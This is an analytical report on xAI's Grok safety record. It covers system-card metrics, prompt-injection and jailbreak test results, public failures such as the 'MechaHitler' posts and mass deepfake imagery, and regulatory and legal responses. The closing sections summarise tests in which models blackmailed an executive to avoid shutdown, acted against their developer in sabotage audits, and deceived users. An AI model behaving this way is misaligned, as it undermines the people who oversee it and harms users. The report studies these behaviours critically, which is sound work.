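xAI's cards have become longer, but changes in the tests make it hard to tell whether its models have become safer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. For Grok 4.5 in July the rate was 0.67%, and for Grok 4.6 in August it was 1.90%. The last two figures come from "MASK-Rectified", in which an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a fair correction, because an actor is not a liar. It also means that some of the lies counted in 2025 may have been role-play. Without an older model's score under the new grading, there is no way to tell how much of the fall reflects greater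 honesty. SpaceXAI described the Grok 4.5 result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result", so the test had stopped working as a limit.

xAI never set a limit for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the test it borrowed from Anthropic, a user asks a question and suggests a false answer. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, rose to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, and fell to 4% for Grok 4.20. For Grok 4.20, xAI also tried a test of its own, in which it gave the model pairs of conversations with users who held opposite opinions. The answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, almost the same as for Grok 4. Grok had apparently learned to resist false facts but still adjusted its views to suit the user. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cover only the factual kind.

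| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty | Sycophancy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, direct | 17 November 2025 | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | 0.01% (xAI's own test) |
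| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | 0.04% (xAI's own test) |

The Grok 4.20 card included two other tests and a sabotage audit that the next two cards omit. In one test, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was working on succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. In the other, the model carried out 30% of openly malicious tasks when it worked as an agent, up from 14%. These are the worst trends in any of the cards. In the audit, xAI checked whether Grok 4.20 would sabotage its user or xAI itself. The model acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4.

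The card for Grok 4.6, the model before the current one, has the most thorough safety tests in some areas. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version so they could check its hacking ability, and reports that the model refused every dangerous request in the company's own sets of biology and chemistry questions. On HackerBench, it complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, against 22.8% to 35.7% for three rival models. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test, so its results, including the record Deutscher reported for Grok 4.7, need outside confirmation. Between Grok 4.5 and 4.6, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks, but fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's own set.

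SpaceXAI also says that Grok 4.6 falls below its framework's safety thresholds for knowledge useful for weapons. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test, again about three times the experts' average. The framework in force gives no figure to compare that score with.

The cards now appear much sooner after launch. The one for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after Axios reported the launch, compared with six weeks for Grok 4. Unless xAI had posted an earlier version, even that delay could be a problem under SB 53, which requires a transparency report no later than a new model's release. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as the release. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected several results and listed the changes.

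### Scores from outside

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The nonprofit SaferAI, where they did this work, had given xAI 18% in its own ratings in July 2025, when xAI had published only a draft of its framework.

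These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They also show that other companies share several of xAI's weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies rely on phrases such as "may consider" and do not make clear who has the final say, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, though xAI's two limits from 2025 were at least measurable despite their faults.

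xAI has failed more clearly on disclosure. In its 2025 transparency index, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tying it for last place. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records a zero for how the company acquires training data, with the comment that it had provided no information. That is a little harsh, because the Grok 4 model card names broad sources such as public internet data and users' data, though only in one sentence.

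The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that assesses what companies do as well as what they publish. A panel of outside experts grades each company on more than thirty indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, xAI got a D, with a score of 1.17 where an A is worth 4. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and most of the Chinese companies scored close to xAI. xAI had scored 1.23 in July, so the framework and several model cards it published between the two editions did not raise its score, though the panel and the indicators also changed. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its open letter in March 2023, so hostility to him is unlikely to explain the grade.

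## How Grok has behaved in use and in outside tests

xAI has changed Grok's instructions and image tools many times on a live network with millions of users, so Grok's public mistakes are fairly direct evidence of what got past the company's checks, though not of how well it tested for help with weapons or hacking.

### Three bad sets of instructions in five months

In February 2025, users found an order in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the system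 was working as it should. Outsiders could catch the change because xAI let them read the prompt, but no colleague had checked it before it altered what Grok told the public about the company's owner.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation three months later. On 14 May, Grok began answering posts on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme of Musk's own posts. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, but did not say who. In the same week Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Grok later attributed this answer to the same change, but a chatbot's account of its own errors is just more generated text and does not establish the cause.

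xAI admitted that the May change had got round its existing review process. It promised further checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also announced the round-the-clock monitoring team.

The worst failure came eight weeks later, on 8 July, when Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code outside the model, which had put old instructions back into the prompt. The instructions were not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post being answered, so Grok answered extremist posts in the same tone. The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new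 prompt. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

The May reforms should have prevented at least part of this. A review of prompt changes has to cover all code that adds text to the prompt, and by xAI's own account some of that code was not covered. Publishing the prompt could not have exposed instructions that were missing from the public file, but it did expose a related line, added two days before the scandal, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI also removed that line on 8 July. As for the monitoring team, xAI said it noticed the bad posts that morning, but it did not switch off Grok's replies until mid-afternoon.

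xAI blamed one employee in February and an unauthorised change in May. It did not attribute the July failure to a rogue employee, so that failure is better evidence of how the company worked. Generating a few hundred trial replies to antisemitic posts before the update went live would very probably have revealed the problem, and doing so takes no specialist knowledge.

Grok 4 came out the next day with another fault of this kind. When users asked for its opinion on a divisive subject, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had written. Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians and found no instruction in the prompt that would explain it. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it had looked for its maker's opinions. The company then added an instruction to the prompt telling Grok to reach its own conclusions.

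These fixes dealt with particular outputs, and similar ones appeared later. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. In other episodes, Grok gave wrong ballot deadlines for several US states in 2024 and offered sexualised companion characters that children could access. Private chats with Grok appeared in search engines in August 2025, and that November Grok rated Musk above famous athletes and thinkers.

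### From a loose image generator to mass "undressing"

xAI had chosen light restrictions on images from the start. When it added an image generator to Grok-2 in August 2024, users quickly made fake pictures of politicians with guns and of celebrities in underwear. Musk promoted Grok as "the most fun AI in the world".

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which turns pictures into short videos and had a "spicy" setting. A reporter at The Verge asked it to show Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival, chose that setting, and got a video of her topless without asking for nudity. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the product did not enforce the ban even for one of the most obvious names a tester could try.

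By then users had found that they could reply to a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Such cases surfaced in May 2025, at least seven months before the scandal. According to Virginia's later lawsuit, xAI opened image editing to all users in December. The practice became a craze at the end of that month, and Grok posted the results publicly beneath the original photographs. The Post reported that X's safety staff had warned about this risk.

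The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, produced the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted. It counted about 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, and took a random sample of 20,000. An AI tool sorted the sample, and people checked the images that seemed to show children. About 13,000 of the sampled images, or 65%, were photorealistic and sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. The same proportions across all 4.6 million images would mean about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

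Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, but the smaller one rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definitions matter more than sampling error. The Center counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not agreed to them. Reviewers judged age by appearance. The sample left out everything made in Grok's app and on its website, where researchers found more explicit material.

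Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, not a minimum, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. The Center is not a neutral party, since X sued it in 2023, in a case a judge dismissed. But the New York Times made its own estimate with a narrower definition and got 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, so the order of magnitude of Grok's sexualised output is secure.

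### Whether the restrictions held

On 9 January 2026 xAI began letting only paying subscribers get images in replies from Grok's X account, though anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X and the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, called this "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

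*Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports that testers with a free account could still get revealing fakes fairly easily on 15 January. In a more systematic test by Reuters, nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and told Grok that the subjects had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The second round came two weeks after the announced fix, so a lack of time to repair the tool no longer explained Grok's compliance.

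By 19 March xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to paying subscribers in the app and on the website. Payment makes abusers easier to identify, but it does not stop the model from complying with their requests. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

On 14 January Musk said he knew of no nude pictures of minors made with Grok, and put the number at "literally zero". The Center's count does not directly contradict this, because it includes children in revealing clothes. His denial is harder to reconcile with a finding by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, which examined about 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's website and app. It judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual acts.

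The company later took a more careful position. In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent also had no place on Grok. It said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. The people who made these images are to blame, but typing "put her in a bikini" takes no skill, and a company that tested its editing tool for abuse would try that request early.

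### Governments respond

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X told it about new safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. These were the fastest sanctions, and they came while xAI was making most of its changes.

The larger investigations have moved slowly. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on 26 January under the EU's law on large online platforms. One question is whether X sent regulators a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Because X wrote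 the reports itself, they are some of the clearest evidence of a missing check. The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, the week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) explains that the €120 million fine the EU imposed on X in late 2025 concerned other matters, such as its blue checkmarks.

In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The case therefore concerns X's duties as a network and cannot settle whether xAI tested its model properly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. X corrected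 this, and Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has made no finding on whether X broke the law. If it finds that X did, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of breaking state law. No court had ruled on the accusation. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

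Three American states have since sued. Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws, Rankin reports. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to win users and misled the public in January about their fixes. It claims that for them "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It also quotes published prompts in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" need not mean someone is underage. Those quotations can be checked, but the claim about motive will need internal documents, since both suits draw heavily on news reports.

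New Mexico filed an 83-page complaint on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). According to The Express Tribune's *Mexico [sic] sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), the state alleges that Musk and xAI deployed Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, and that they trained it on children's photographs from X. If the state can prove that these warnings were given, the case will be much more informative about xAI's safety work than another count of images. None of the three states has yet had to prove its allegations at trial.

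### The Pentagon contract

Other parts of government were buying Grok. On 14 July 2025, six days after the MechaHitler posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned xAI's award in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation. In January 2026, as regulators were opening cases over Grok's images, Hegseth announced that Grok would go onto the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. He wanted models free of ideological limits on lawful military uses. A coalition of advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked the White House to suspend Grok across federal agencies.

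The scandals on X are only moderate evidence for these objections. The military would use the same underlying model, but it can write its own system prompt and does not need a bot that replies to strangers, so it would not inherit the instructions that caused the July posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that officials at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, had warned that Grok was too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. For an analyst who wants a second opinion on intelligence, that concern is more relevant than the scandals on X.

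### Tests against rivals

Judged by incidents, Grok looks worse than its rivals partly because it answers in public, while most of ChatGPT's mistakes happen in private chats. Controlled tests reduce this bias by giving several models the same requests. But each test covers particular versions on a particular date, and a poor result does not show whether the safety team was too small, the safety team was overruled or the result was a deliberate choice. All the tests below used models older than Grok 4.5, so they do not show whether the newest safeguards work.

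To assess children's use, Common Sense Media set up accounts for ages 13 to 17 and tested Grok's app, website and X account. The website never asked for a user's age, and the app accepted any birth date the tester entered. With "Kids Mode" on, Grok still produced sexualised images. In long conversations the companion meant for teenagers, a red panda called Good Rudi, began replying in the adult characters' voices with explicit content. Grok responded properly to the most explicit statements about self-harm but missed subtler signs. The published summary gives examples but no failure rates or scores for rival chatbots, though a director at the organisation said Grok was among the worst it had assessed.

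The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, held more than 25,000 chats with Grok and five rival models between August and October 2025 and scored how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Claude came first with 80 points out of 100, ChatGPT got 57, and Grok came last with 21. The League's treatment of some anti-Zionist statements as bias is contested, but all six models faced the same questions. The result suggests that xAI's repairs after July removed the MechaHitler persona but did not make Grok good at countering bigotry.

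In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same conversation with a simulated user whose delusions were getting worse. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were in the riskier group, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more careful as the conversation went on. Gemini was in the riskier group even though Google has far more safety staff than xAI had.

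In July 2025, the security firm SplxAI tested Grok 4's resistance to deliberate misuse with more than 1,000 attack scenarios. With no system prompt, the model withstood fewer than 1% of the security attacks, compared with about a third for GPT-4o. With a system prompt that included safety instructions, it withstood more than 90%. SplxAI sells this kind of protection, so it had a reason to publicise the contrast. Still, the gap suggests that xAI had put little refusal training into the model itself and relied on instructions added afterwards. Such instructions are quick to write but, as the events of that month showed, easy to break by accident.

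Grok stands out less in tests of whether a model will act against its operators. In June 2025 Anthropic had models manage email at a fictional company, where messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Grok 3 Beta blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs, the same rate as GPT-4.1, while Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96%. In October Anthropic used an automated auditor to test 14 models in a wider range of situations, and Grok 4 was among those that deceived users most. Anthropic competes with xAI, but it had reported a worse blackmail score for its own model than for Grok.
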